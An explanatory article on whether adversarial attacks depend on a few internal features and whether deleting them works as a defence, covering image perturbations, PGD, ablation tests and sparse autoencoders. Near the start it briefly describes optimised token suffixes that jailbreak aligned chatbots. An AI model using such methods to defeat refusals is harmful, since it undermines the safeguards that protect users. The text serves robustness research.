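# Do adversarial attacks depend on a few critical features, and does removing those features stop them?

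## What would it mean for an attack to depend on a few features?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. According to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that altered emails could get past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks. Many defences seemed to work against weak attacks but then failed against stronger ones.

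If an attack does its damage through a small part of the input or of the network's internal activity, a defender might be able to stop it by finding and deleting that part. Whether this can work depends on what "through a small part" means, and people have used such phrases to mean several different things.

### An image attack and a prompt attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known image example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted a photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, the image classifier under attack, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still show this example. The difference between the altered input and the original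 is called the perturbation. This one is dense, meaning that it changes most input values slightly, and it works because the many tiny changes all push the classifier the same way. A sparse perturbation changes only a few values.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an attack on language models, specifically chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker adds a string of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) to the request. An optimisation program chooses the string to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One string can work for many requests, and to some degree on models other than the one used to find it. NIST calls such a prompt a jailbreak, meaning one intended to get around the restrictions on a model's output.

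### How attackers measure and make a perturbation

Researchers who study image attacks usually limit the size of the perturbation and ask whether an attack exists within that limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three common measures of that size. For example, a picture might have three grey pixels, each with the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

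L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel. If three pixels start at 0.5 and become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, the L-infinity distance is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if only one of them had changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. If the same pixels instead become 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the changes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. L0 is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each changed, so turning only the first pixel white gives an L0 distance of 1.

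| New pixel values | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The number of pixels an attack changes depends more on how the perturbation is limited than on the model. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel separately, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving a pixel alone, and the perturbation comes out dense even if the model relies on a handful of pixels. An L0 limit caps the number of pixels changed, so the perturbation comes out sparse even if the model relies on all of them.

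An attacker who can see inside the model usually uses its gradient, which measures how fast the model's error would rise if a given input value rose. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats both steps many times.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is about the strongest attack possible using only gradients. In symbols, one step is x′ = Π(x + α·sign(∇L)), where L is the error, α is the step size and Π pulls the result back within the allowed range. This version of the step uses only the gradient's sign, so it changes a pixel that barely affects the model's output as much as one that affects it strongly. The perturbation alone therefore doesn't show which pixels made the attack succeed.

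### What counts as a feature

Across this research, a feature is broadly any unit whose value an experimenter can read and change. In the input, these units are pixels or tokens. Inside a network, they include neurons and channels. A neuron is a single computed number, and a channel in an image classifier is the grid of numbers that one learned pattern detector produces as it scans the image.

Language models also have attention heads, small components that move information between token positions. The model keeps a running list of numbers for each position. At each position, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, reads mostly from the heavily weighted ones, and adds what it has read to the list at the current position. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, explain that one set of learned parameters determines where the head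 reads and another determines what it writes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the pair and raises the score of "Prize" as the next word.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that researchers train on another network's activations (its internal values). It rewrites them as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry is an SAE feature. Researchers use SAEs because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, while a dictionary entry may stand for one recognisable thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many such interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

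An attack can depend on few features or many, according to whether we count pixels, neurons or SAE features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, so an attack that runs through one SAE feature may run through thousands of neurons. Similarly, changing one pixel can change the activations of a great many neurons later in the network.

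There are also two ways to make the claim trivially true. If researchers can define the units after seeing the attack, every attack depends on exactly one feature, the direction of its own perturbation. Every attack on a classifier also depends on the few output scores that determine the label. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a milder form of this second problem. Restoring a single component late in the network can repair the output even when much of the important computation happened earlier, because that component already reflects the earlier computation. "Few features" is therefore informative only if researchers define the units before seeing the attack and look well before the output.

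### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that attacks depend on a few features may mean any of these:

- An attacker can succeed by changing only a few features.
- An ordinary dense attack, which changes nearly everything, does its damage through a few features.
- Removing those features protects the model.

A classifier can be vulnerable to changes in a few features even if a particular attack doesn't depend on them. For example, a classifier might multiply each of 101 pixels by a weight, add up the results, and change its answer if the total rises by at least 8. One pixel has a weight of 20 and the other hundred each have a weight of 1. An attacker can change the answer by raising the heavily weighted pixel by 0.5, which raises the total by 10. A dense attack might instead raise every pixel by 0.1, which adds 2 to the total through the heavily weighted pixel and 10 through the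 others. Restoring the heavily weighted pixel to its clean value still leaves the total up by 10, so the dense attack still works. Attacks that change very few pixels do succeed on real classifiers, but their success isn't evidence that PGD depends on a few pixels.

Researchers have to test the parts of a dense attack individually to learn how it works. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this with 200 photographs. For each one, they averaged perturbations from 270 networks, split the result along the outline of the object, and tested the two pieces separately on four other networks. Those networks classified 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. The piece inside the outline lowered their accuracy to 32.2–37.0%, depending on the attack method, while the background piece lowered it only to 60.6–69.0%,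 although the background takes up more of the picture.

So some parts of a dense perturbation can matter more than others, but this doesn't show that the attack depends on only a few features. The objects filled about 45% of the picture, and for one attack method, the whole perturbation lowered accuracy to 13.2%, well below the accuracy with the object part alone.

Suppose an attack works by driving a single neuron, A. Deleting A stops that attack. But if driving another neuron, B, would work just as well, an attacker who knows A was deleted can search again and find an attack that drives B.

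There is reason to expect alternatives of this kind. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and nearly all the runs for a given image ended with a similar error. The perturbations reached from different starting points were nearly perpendicular to one another. So one image has very many perturbations that do about equal harm and have little in common pixel by pixel. They could still all act through the same internal units, which Mądry and colleagues did not examine.

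An experimenter who has the clean image can return A to its clean value, which is called restoration. A deployed model receives only the attacked image, so its defence has to blank A out (ablation) or scale it down (attenuation). If the defence cannot distinguish attacked images from clean ones, it does this to both, which lowers accuracy on clean images if the model relies on A to recognise them.

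### Necessary, sufficient, redundant, fragile

Two tests make the claim about dense attacks precise. A set of features is necessary to an attack if the attack fails when those features are restored to their clean values and everything else is left as the attack set it. A set is sufficient if putting its attacked values into an otherwise clean run produces the wrong output. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a neural network for proteins, uses a stricter sufficiency test, which deletes every component except the chosen ones and checks whether the behaviour remains. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

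The effect of removing a feature depends on how it combines with others. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these combinations into three kinds of logic gate. In an AND gate, the effect needs every input, so removing any one stops it. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so the effect stops only when all of them are removed. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' contributions sum, so removing one only weakens the effect.

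An attack built like an OR gate is redundant because it has several separate subsets of features, each sufficient on its own. An experimenter who deletes these subsets one at a time sees the attack succeed every time and may wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Language models behave somewhat like this on ordinary tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables the head that normally does the job, and then take over. In one measurement, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

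A result from logic specifies exactly how much a defender must remove. For any prediction, *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) considers two kinds of minimal feature set. In the first kind, the features' values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. In the second, changing the features' values can change the prediction even if all the other features stay fixed. Every set of the first kind shares at least one feature with every set of the second kind.

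If a defender can only restore features of an attacked input to their clean values, stopping the attack requires restoring at least one feature from every subset that suffices for the attack. If A and B together suffice, and so do A and C, then restoring A stops the attack, and so does restoring both B and C. If A and B each suffice alone, both must be restored. If there are ten sufficient subsets that share no features, the defender must restore at least ten features.

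Finding a sparse attack is a different problem from stopping an attack by removing features. A sparse attack starts from a clean input and can change a few features to any new values. If changing a set of k features can flip the answer, there is an adversarial example at L0 distance k, a link that *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) sets out formally. Removal starts from an attacked input and can only return features to their original values.

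A fragile attack, the opposite of a redundant one, needs many features at once, so removing almost any of them breaks it. AND gates produce this fragility, and so does addition when the sum barely exceeds the threshold. For example, a classifier might sum 100 pixels, each with weight 1, and change its answer when the total rises by 9.5. A dense attack that adds 0.1 to every pixel raises the total by 10 and succeeds. Restoring any six pixels reduces the rise to 9.4, and the attack fails.

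A researcher who used a clever method to pick out those six pixels could truthfully report that restoring 6% of the image stops the attack, but would be wrong to add that the attack was concentrated in them. They carried 6% of its effect, and six pixels drawn at random would have done as well. The sufficiency test shows this, because the six pixels alone raise the total by only 0.6, far short of 9.5.

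Some attacks are likely to be fragile because of how attackers make them. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that works, like the earliest ones that Carlini and Wagner review, barely crosses the decision boundary. PGD keeps raising the error for as long as its limit allows, so it often ends well past the boundary. A slightly larger margin can greatly increase how much a defender has to restore. If the attacker in the example adds 0.12 to each pixel instead of 0.1, the defender has to restore 21 pixels instead of six.

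## How do researchers find a critical subset and test it?

A large network can have millions of neurons, so nobody can test every subset of them. Researchers usually rank the features by a measure that takes little compute, then intervene on the top few to see whether the attack still works. The intervention is needed because a high rank alone doesn't show that the attack depends on a feature.

In the formulas below, x is the clean input, x′ is the attacked input, and hᵢ(x) is the value of feature i when the model processes x. We use s to measure how well the attack is doing. For example, s could be the wrong label's score minus the right label's, so the attack succeeds when s is above zero.

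### Four ways to rank features

The simplest method compares the clean run with the attacked run and ranks features by how much they changed:

Dᵢ = |hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)|

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built this measure into a tool for inspecting attacks on ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier. An expert used the tool on a picture of a panda that the classifier labeled "guenon monkey" after the attack. The channel that changed most in one layer detects round black patches. Its neurons over the panda's ear were active on the clean picture but not on the attacked one. The expert traced this to an earlier channel that had failed to detect the ear's black-and-white outline. This is a plausible account of one image, but the expert inferred it from the activations and did not test whether restoring the channel would bring back the "panda"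 label.

A large change to a feature may have little effect on the output. Ranking pixels by the size of their change is often useless, because an attack with an L-infinity limit may change nearly every pixel by the same amount.

Multiplying a feature's value by the gradient takes the model's sensitivity into account:

Gᵢ = hᵢ(x′) · ∂s/∂hᵢ

Multiplying feature i's value by its gradient estimates how far s would fall if the feature went to zero. A neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 3 gets a score of 6. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, derive the pixel version by multiplying each pixel by a factor set to 1 and finding how the output responds to a small change in that factor. They also point out that the gradient alone is a poor guide, because in a linear classifier it is just the weights, which are the same for every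 image.

Researchers estimate the effect of restoring a feature by multiplying its change, hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x), by the gradient. In the earlier classifier with 101 pixels, the dense attack raised every pixel by 0.1, so ranking by change alone would tie all 101. Multiplying by the gradient gives 2 for the pixel with weight 20 and 0.1 for each of the others. These estimates are exact for a linear model. In a neural network they can be far off, because the gradient describes only small changes and deleting a feature may be a large one.

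Greedy deletion uses actual tests in place of estimates. The experimenter starts with a set R that contains every feature and restores all of them, so the attack fails. The experimenter then goes through the features one by one and drops each one that turns out to be unnecessary:

R ← R ∖ {i} if s ≤ 0 when only the features in R ∖ {i} are restored

This takes n tests for n features, whereas testing every subset would take 2ⁿ. As long as restoring extra features never makes the attack work again, the final set contains no unnecessary features. It may not be the smallest such set, and testing the features in a different order may produce a different one. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the same loop with a much stricter test. At each step, a search tool checks whether any adversarial example exists within a distance limit while the features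 in the set keep their clean values.

A learned mask considers all the features together. Each feature gets a number mᵢ between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (remove it), and an optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise

s(m) + λ Σ mᵢ

where s(m) is the attack's score with the mask applied and λ is the price of removing a feature. Fong and Vedaldi used masks of this kind to explain ordinary classifications. In what they call the deletion game, the optimiser looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier lose the object. In the preservation game, it looks for the smallest region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the object.

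Cao and colleagues applied the preservation idea to channels inside a network. They look for the set F that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; F))² + λ|F|

where p(x) is the network's normal prediction, p(x; F) is its prediction using only the channels in F, and |F| is the number of channels. An exact search would take too long, so they let each channel be partly in the set, which turns the problem into a learned mask. For one photograph of a deer, they found two sets that were about equally good, because two different channels both detected the deer's head. A small set that comes out of a mask may therefore be one of several, and the optimiser's choice among them is partly chance.

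### What each intervention tests

| Intervention | Run | New value of the feature | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | Attacked | Its clean value | Whether the attack needs this feature's attacked value |
| Patching in attacked values | Clean | Its attacked value | Whether this value is enough to cause the wrong output |
| Ablation | Attacked | Zero or an average | Whether deleting the feature stops the attack |
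| Ablation | Clean | Zero or an average | Whether the model needs the feature for its normal work |
| Attenuation | Either | Its current value times a number between 0 and 1 | How much of the feature has to go, and what that costs on clean inputs |

Papers can use different terms for the same experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoration "denoising" and describe it as a test of which activations are sufficient to bring back normal behaviour. The same result also means that the attack needed the values the experimenter overwrote, so another paper may present it as a finding about necessity.

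Patching is more specific than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component can spoil the answer if the component carries any relevant information, including the fact that the sentence is in English. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" affects only the components whose activations differ between the two prompts. A clean input and its attacked version differ only by the perturbation, so patching between them isolates the attack's effect in the same way.

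Ablation can also push a network into a state it does not normally reach. If a neuron's value usually lies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero may disturb the network more than the attack did. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly better to replace the value with its average than with zero.

### Why a defender can't rely on restoration

Restoration needs the clean input, which a defender doesn't have, and restoring every pixel simply gives the model the clean image.

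Deletion works best against attacks that add false evidence. It does little against attacks that hide true evidence, where restoration may work instead. In the panda example, if the expert was right, the attack did part of its damage by suppressing the neurons that respond to the ear. Restoring those neurons would undo that damage, but ablating them would not. For example, a classifier might output "panda" whenever an ear neuron is above 0.5. The neuron's value is 0.8 on the clean image, and the attack lowers it to 0.2. Restoring it to 0.8 corrects the output, but setting it to zero or halving it to 0.1 moves it further from the threshold.

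The defender also has to choose which features to delete. Ranking features by how much they change requires both the clean run and the attacked run, as does optimising a mask by restoring features. A successful restoration shows where an attack acts, but to show that a defence could work, the experimenter has to choose and ablate the features using only the attacked input.

### An attack that single-feature tests miss

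Suppose an attack changes four features, a, b, c and d. It succeeds if a and b both have their attacked values, and it also succeeds if c and d both do.

| Features restored | Sufficient pair left intact | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| a or b alone | c and d | Succeeds |
| c or d alone | a and b | Succeeds |
| a and b | c and d | Succeeds |
| c and d | a and b | Succeeds |
| a and c | None | Fails |

Testing features one at a time can miss those that matter in combination. If an attack's score depends on the larger of a × b and c × d, and all four features equal 1 during the attack, then restoring any one feature to its clean value doesn't stop the attack, because the larger product is still 1. A gradient may not help for the same reason. Patching any one attacked value into the clean run doesn't produce a wrong answer either, because each feature needs its partner. But restoring both a and c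 stops the attack, because it lowers both products.

Testing pairs would reveal this, but a network with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs. Greedy deletion works better here because it starts with all the features restored. It goes through them in alphabetical order, dropping a, keeping b, dropping c and keeping d. This leaves {b, d}, which also stops the attack.

The pair {a, b} is enough to cause the wrong answer, but removing that pair doesn't prevent it. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, saw a similar mismatch in ordinary image classification. They gradually replaced a photograph with a neutral image, such as a blurred copy, and looked for the order of replacement that kept the original label longest and the order that lost it soonest. The parts replaced last in the first order were often not the parts replaced first in the second. In some photographs,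 any one of several parts was enough to keep the label, while in others the label changed so easily that it was unclear which part should be replaced first.

### The hitting-set rule

Restoring a and c works because every sufficient subset contains at least one of them, which is the previous section's rule for a removal set. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. The rule assumes that restoring other features never revives an attack or interferes with an intact subset.

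The idea comes from fault diagnosis, where Raymond Reiter studied it in the 1980s. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a version for classifiers. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a given label, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different label. Every explanation and every counterexample must give different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, an input could contain both, and the classifier would have to give it two different labels.

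One experiment used a small network that tells a handwritten 5 from a 6. Twenty pixels could be either black or white, and the rest of the image was fixed. A search found 20 explanations of the label "5", each consisting of one black pixel, and a single counterexample, in which all 20 pixels are white. An attacker who can change only those pixels must therefore turn all of them white, so keeping any one black stops the attack.

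These explanations apply to every possible input, whereas an adversarial example has to stay close to a particular one. Huang and Marques-Silva proved the duality for a single input and a distance limit. In their version, an explanation is a minimal set of features such that no adversarial example exists within the limit if those features keep their clean values. Such a set must include at least one feature from every group that an attacker could change to flip the label.

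One example shows that the critical set depends on how much the attacker may change each input. A classifier has two inputs, both equal to 1. With an L-infinity limit of 0.5, the attacker can flip the label only by changing both inputs, so the attack is fragile and holding either input fixed prevents it. With a limit of 1, changing either input to 0 is enough, so the attack is redundant and the defender has to hold both inputs fixed.

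This guarantee is much stronger than the result of a typical removal experiment. A set that stops the attack on one image blocks only the sufficient subsets in that image's perturbation, while an explanation in this sense blocks every attack within the limit. Such an explanation is also harder to find. According to *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), computing a set that guarantees a prediction takes more calls to a logic solver than computing a set that can change it. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that existing logic-based methods could handle only networks with a few tens of units. Their own method can use any suitable tool that searches for adversarial examples, but experiments on large networks still mostly rely on rankings and masks, which can miss sufficient subsets.

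### Controls

A sound test compares the chosen subset with random subsets of the same size. In the four-feature example, four of the six possible pairs stop the attack, so a random pair works two times in three. A ranking that selects a and c does little better than a random draw.

The experimenter also has to measure accuracy on clean inputs after the removal, because deleting an entire layer would stop most attacks but also ruin the model. On attacked inputs, the useful measure is how often the model recovers the right answer. An attack can also fail because the removal pushes the image to another wrong label or makes a language model produce gibberish, and neither should count as a success.

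Finally, the attacks in the test should differ from those used to choose the subset. With thousands of features and a few dozen attacks, a search can easily find a set that fits those attacks by chance. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of input in the experiment. Testing on new images or prompts shows whether the subset works for other inputs, and testing with a new attack method shows whether it works for other attacks. Neither test shows what happens when an attacker knows about the removal and searches for a new attack.

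### Features that a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. A defender could train one to recognise attacked inputs and then delete the features it relies on most. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, give a reason to doubt that this would work. They studied a probe for truth and used no adversarial inputs, but they tested the same inference.

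Researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. A probe reading one layer could still tell the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. The researchers ranked that layer's 16,384 SAE features once by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe's weights, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

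Next, they deleted 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| A learned mask using probe weights and feature activity | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Deleting the features closest to the probe's weights had half the effect of deleting those high in both rankings, although it removed more than twice as much of the layer's activation. The amount removed therefore doesn't explain the difference. The learned mask shows that the probe did contain useful information, but its weights alone don't reflect how active each feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, features high in both rankings still flipped the most answers,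 at 12.2%, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random features.

In a test with 800 statements, deleting the features that were high in both rankings flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Every answer was still well-formed, but the model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%.

Removing more features didn't always have a larger effect. As the researchers removed more of the features the two rankings shared, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The hitting-set rule assumes this doesn't happen, so its count of features to remove is only a guide for real networks.

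### Regions that matter and features that don't

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared removing part of an image with removing the SAE feature that responds to it. The classifier recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the activations from that stage. Sharma chose eight features that responded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

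Blurring the 3 × 3 block of grid squares around such a patch changed the predicted class in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. Zeroing the corresponding SAE feature across the whole grid never changed the prediction. On average, blurring reduced the right class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by 4.9 points, and zeroing the feature reduced it by 0.1. Sharma measured the effect of zeroing against a run that passed through the SAE with no feature zeroed, so errors in the SAE's reconstruction don't account for it.

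The comparison is uneven because the blur destroys all the detail in up to nine of the 49 grid squares, while the other intervention deletes one of 8,192 features. Sharma also didn't delete features in groups, so several features could carry the same evidence, as in the four-feature example. Still, a feature that reliably marks an important region may contribute almost nothing to the decision by itself. A defender who finds the region an attack exploits therefore can't assume that deleting the matching SAE feature will have the same effect as covering the region.

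### Masks that act as attacks

A learned mask can change a model's answer by creating a new adversarial example. Fong and Vedaldi found this when they used an optimiser to try to delete whatever made GoogLeNet recognise an object. For a picture of a cup, the optimiser produced a mask with fine swirls along the rim. In a picture of a pole, it left the pole in place and added sharp marks to the sky. GoogLeNet no longer recognised either object, but the masks didn't show which features it had used to recognise them.

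Researchers make it harder for a mask to contain a precise pattern by shifting it a few random pixels during the optimisation, building it from a coarse grid, and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also prefer blurring a region to filling it with a flat colour, because a flat fill creates sharp edges.

Sagemüller and Verdier found that smoothing largely solves the problem if it is strong enough, but there is no way to know in advance how strong it must be. Too much smoothing causes other errors. In one photograph of a dog, it moved the highlighted area into a corner. They suggest treating a cluster of suspiciously high scores as a warning sign. In a test on 100 photographs, that cluster disappeared once the smoothing filter was about five pixels wide.

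The same thing can happen when an experimenter optimises a mask to stop an attack, because the mask may act as a second perturbation that cancels the first. Such a mask would probably fail if the experimenter moved it slightly or applied it to a different attack on the same image.

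## Why should an attack's effect be concentrated, or spread out?

Restoration and deletion tests can show whether one attack depends on a few features, but not whether to expect the same of other attacks or other models. Predicting this requires an explanation of why adversarial examples exist, and researchers have proposed several. In one, many tiny changes add up. In the other three, the attacker exploits either patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter, surplus information that the network never learned to ignore, or features whose representations overlap inside the network. A network could be vulnerable for all of these reasons at once.

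### Many tiny changes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, which add up weighted features. If an attacker moves each of n features by ε in the most harmful direction, and the weights have an average size of m, the total moves by εmn. The change to the total therefore grows with n, even though each feature still moves by only ε. Random noise of the same size moves the total much less, because its effects mostly cancel out.

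In one experiment, a linear classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, following the signs of the weights, raised the error rate to 99%. A single step along the sign of the gradient also made a nonlinear network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits. Such a step can work this well only if the network is close to linear around the image, so the result supports the linear account.

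The formula uses only the average weight, so it gives the size of the attack's effect but not how that effect is spread across the features. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features and is correct whenever its score is positive. A clean input scores +10, and the attack changes every feature by 0.02 against the sign of its weight. If every weight is 1, the attack removes 20 points and the score falls to −10. Restoring one feature adds back 0.02 points. Restoring 500 brings the score to 0, so the classifier becomes correct again only when at least 501 features are restored, and these can be any of the 1,000.

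Now suppose that ten features have weights of 60 and the weights of the other 990 add up to 400. The average weight is still 1, so the attack again removes 20 points. Restoring one of the ten returns 1.2 points, and restoring nine returns 10.8, which is enough to make the score positive again. Nine features chosen at random would return only 0.18 points on average. The ten also pass the sufficiency test: attacking them alone lowers the score to −2, while attacking the other 990 lowers it only to +2.

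The concentration of an attack's effect also depends on the attacker's limit. Under an L2 limit, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its weight. If the 990 small weights are all equal, the ten large ones account for 99.6% of the effect, compared with 60% under the L-infinity limit.

The linear account is thus compatible with either pattern, and both occur in trained networks. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured how closely perturbations lined up with the directions that a network amplifies most. Attacks on an ordinary network used all 20 directions examined, but attacks on a compressible network, where a few directions are much stronger than the rest, focused on those few. Each direction can combine many pixels, so an attack that uses few directions may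 still change many pixels.

### What deletion costs

In the example with ten large weights, restoring nine features repairs the input. A defender who doesn't have the clean input might instead permanently delete all ten. This removes the 12 points of damage the attack did through them, but also whatever they contributed to the clean score.

If the ten features contributed 6 of the 10 clean points, deleting them lowers the clean score to 4. The remaining weights add up to 400, so an attacker can bring the score to zero by changing each remaining feature by 4/400 = 0.01. The smallest successful change before the deletion was also 0.01 (10/1,000), so the defender has gained nothing. If the ten features contributed only 1 point, the clean score falls to 9 and the smallest successful change rises to 9/400 = 0.0225.

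| Clean points from the ten features | Clean score after deletion | Smallest successful change per feature | Score under the 0.02 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.0225 | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.01 | −4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0025 | −7 |

In a linear classifier, deletion makes attacks harder only if the deleted features' share of the clean score is smaller than their share of the total weight. The ten features have 60% of the weight, so deleting them helps only if they contribute less than 60% of the clean score. If they contribute 9 points, deletion makes the classifier four times easier to attack. A restoration test can't distinguish the three cases, because restoring nine features stops the attack in each.

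*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) identified directions along which a real image classifier's class scores respond in much the same way for many different images. The network relied on these directions for its correct answers, and attackers could exploit them too. Suppressing the responses along these directions made the network more robust but less accurate. The gain in robustness may also be smaller than it looks, because an attacker can still use the remaining directions.

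### Predictive features that are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why the features an attack uses might carry honest evidence. They define a feature as any function f of the input, so one feature can be a faint pattern across the whole picture. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

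E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is also robust if the agreement survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify inputs, but an adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, so the network learns both kinds.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For example, they would alter a picture of a dog slightly so that a classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures scored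 95.3%.

In a stricter version, they gave every picture of a class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned from the visible animal would do worse than chance on the test, but the new network scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify ordinary photographs.

This doesn't show that all attacks work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that don't exploit such features and can't teach a new network to classify well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful the features are, since the datasets that isolate them come from supervised models. The experiment also doesn't show how many features an attack uses, because the result would be the same whether the "cat" evidence were one pattern or a thousand. The theory more clearly implies that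 deleting the features will reduce clean accuracy.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple kind of data. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, any one of them has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 shifts the average from 0.03 to −0.03, making its sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier that uses it alone keeps 95% accuracy under this attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at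 least 99% clean accuracy on such data has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

This attack is spread as thinly as possible across the inputs. But a network might store the average of the weak features in one neuron, and restoring that neuron's original value would then undo the whole attack. An experimenter could truthfully report that the attack is concentrated in a single neuron, but deleting that neuron would reduce accuracy as much as deleting all 10,000 inputs.

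Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with linear classifiers for handwritten digits. Training only on pixels that correlated fairly well with the label produced a robust classifier, even without attacked images in the training set. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Redundant features

Deletion should work best on features that influence the output but carry no real evidence about the correct label. In the 1,000-feature example, if the ten large-weight features contributed nothing to the clean score, deleting them would raise the smallest successful change from 0.01 to 0.025. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) derived the related result that a classifier using features irrelevant to the true labelling can't be fully robust, however accurate it becomes.

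Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, developed this into a general theory in which attackers exploit redundancy. In one example, a small network reports whether two bits are equal but also receives a third, irrelevant bit. They tried nine settings of the two weights connecting the third bit to the network. The network was right on all eight possible inputs when both weights were zero, but wrong on four or six of them with every other setting.

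For larger networks they measure redundancy with entropy, H, roughly the average number of bits needed to record something. If T(X) is what the network extracts from an input X, its redundancy is

R = H(T(X)) − H(T_min(X))

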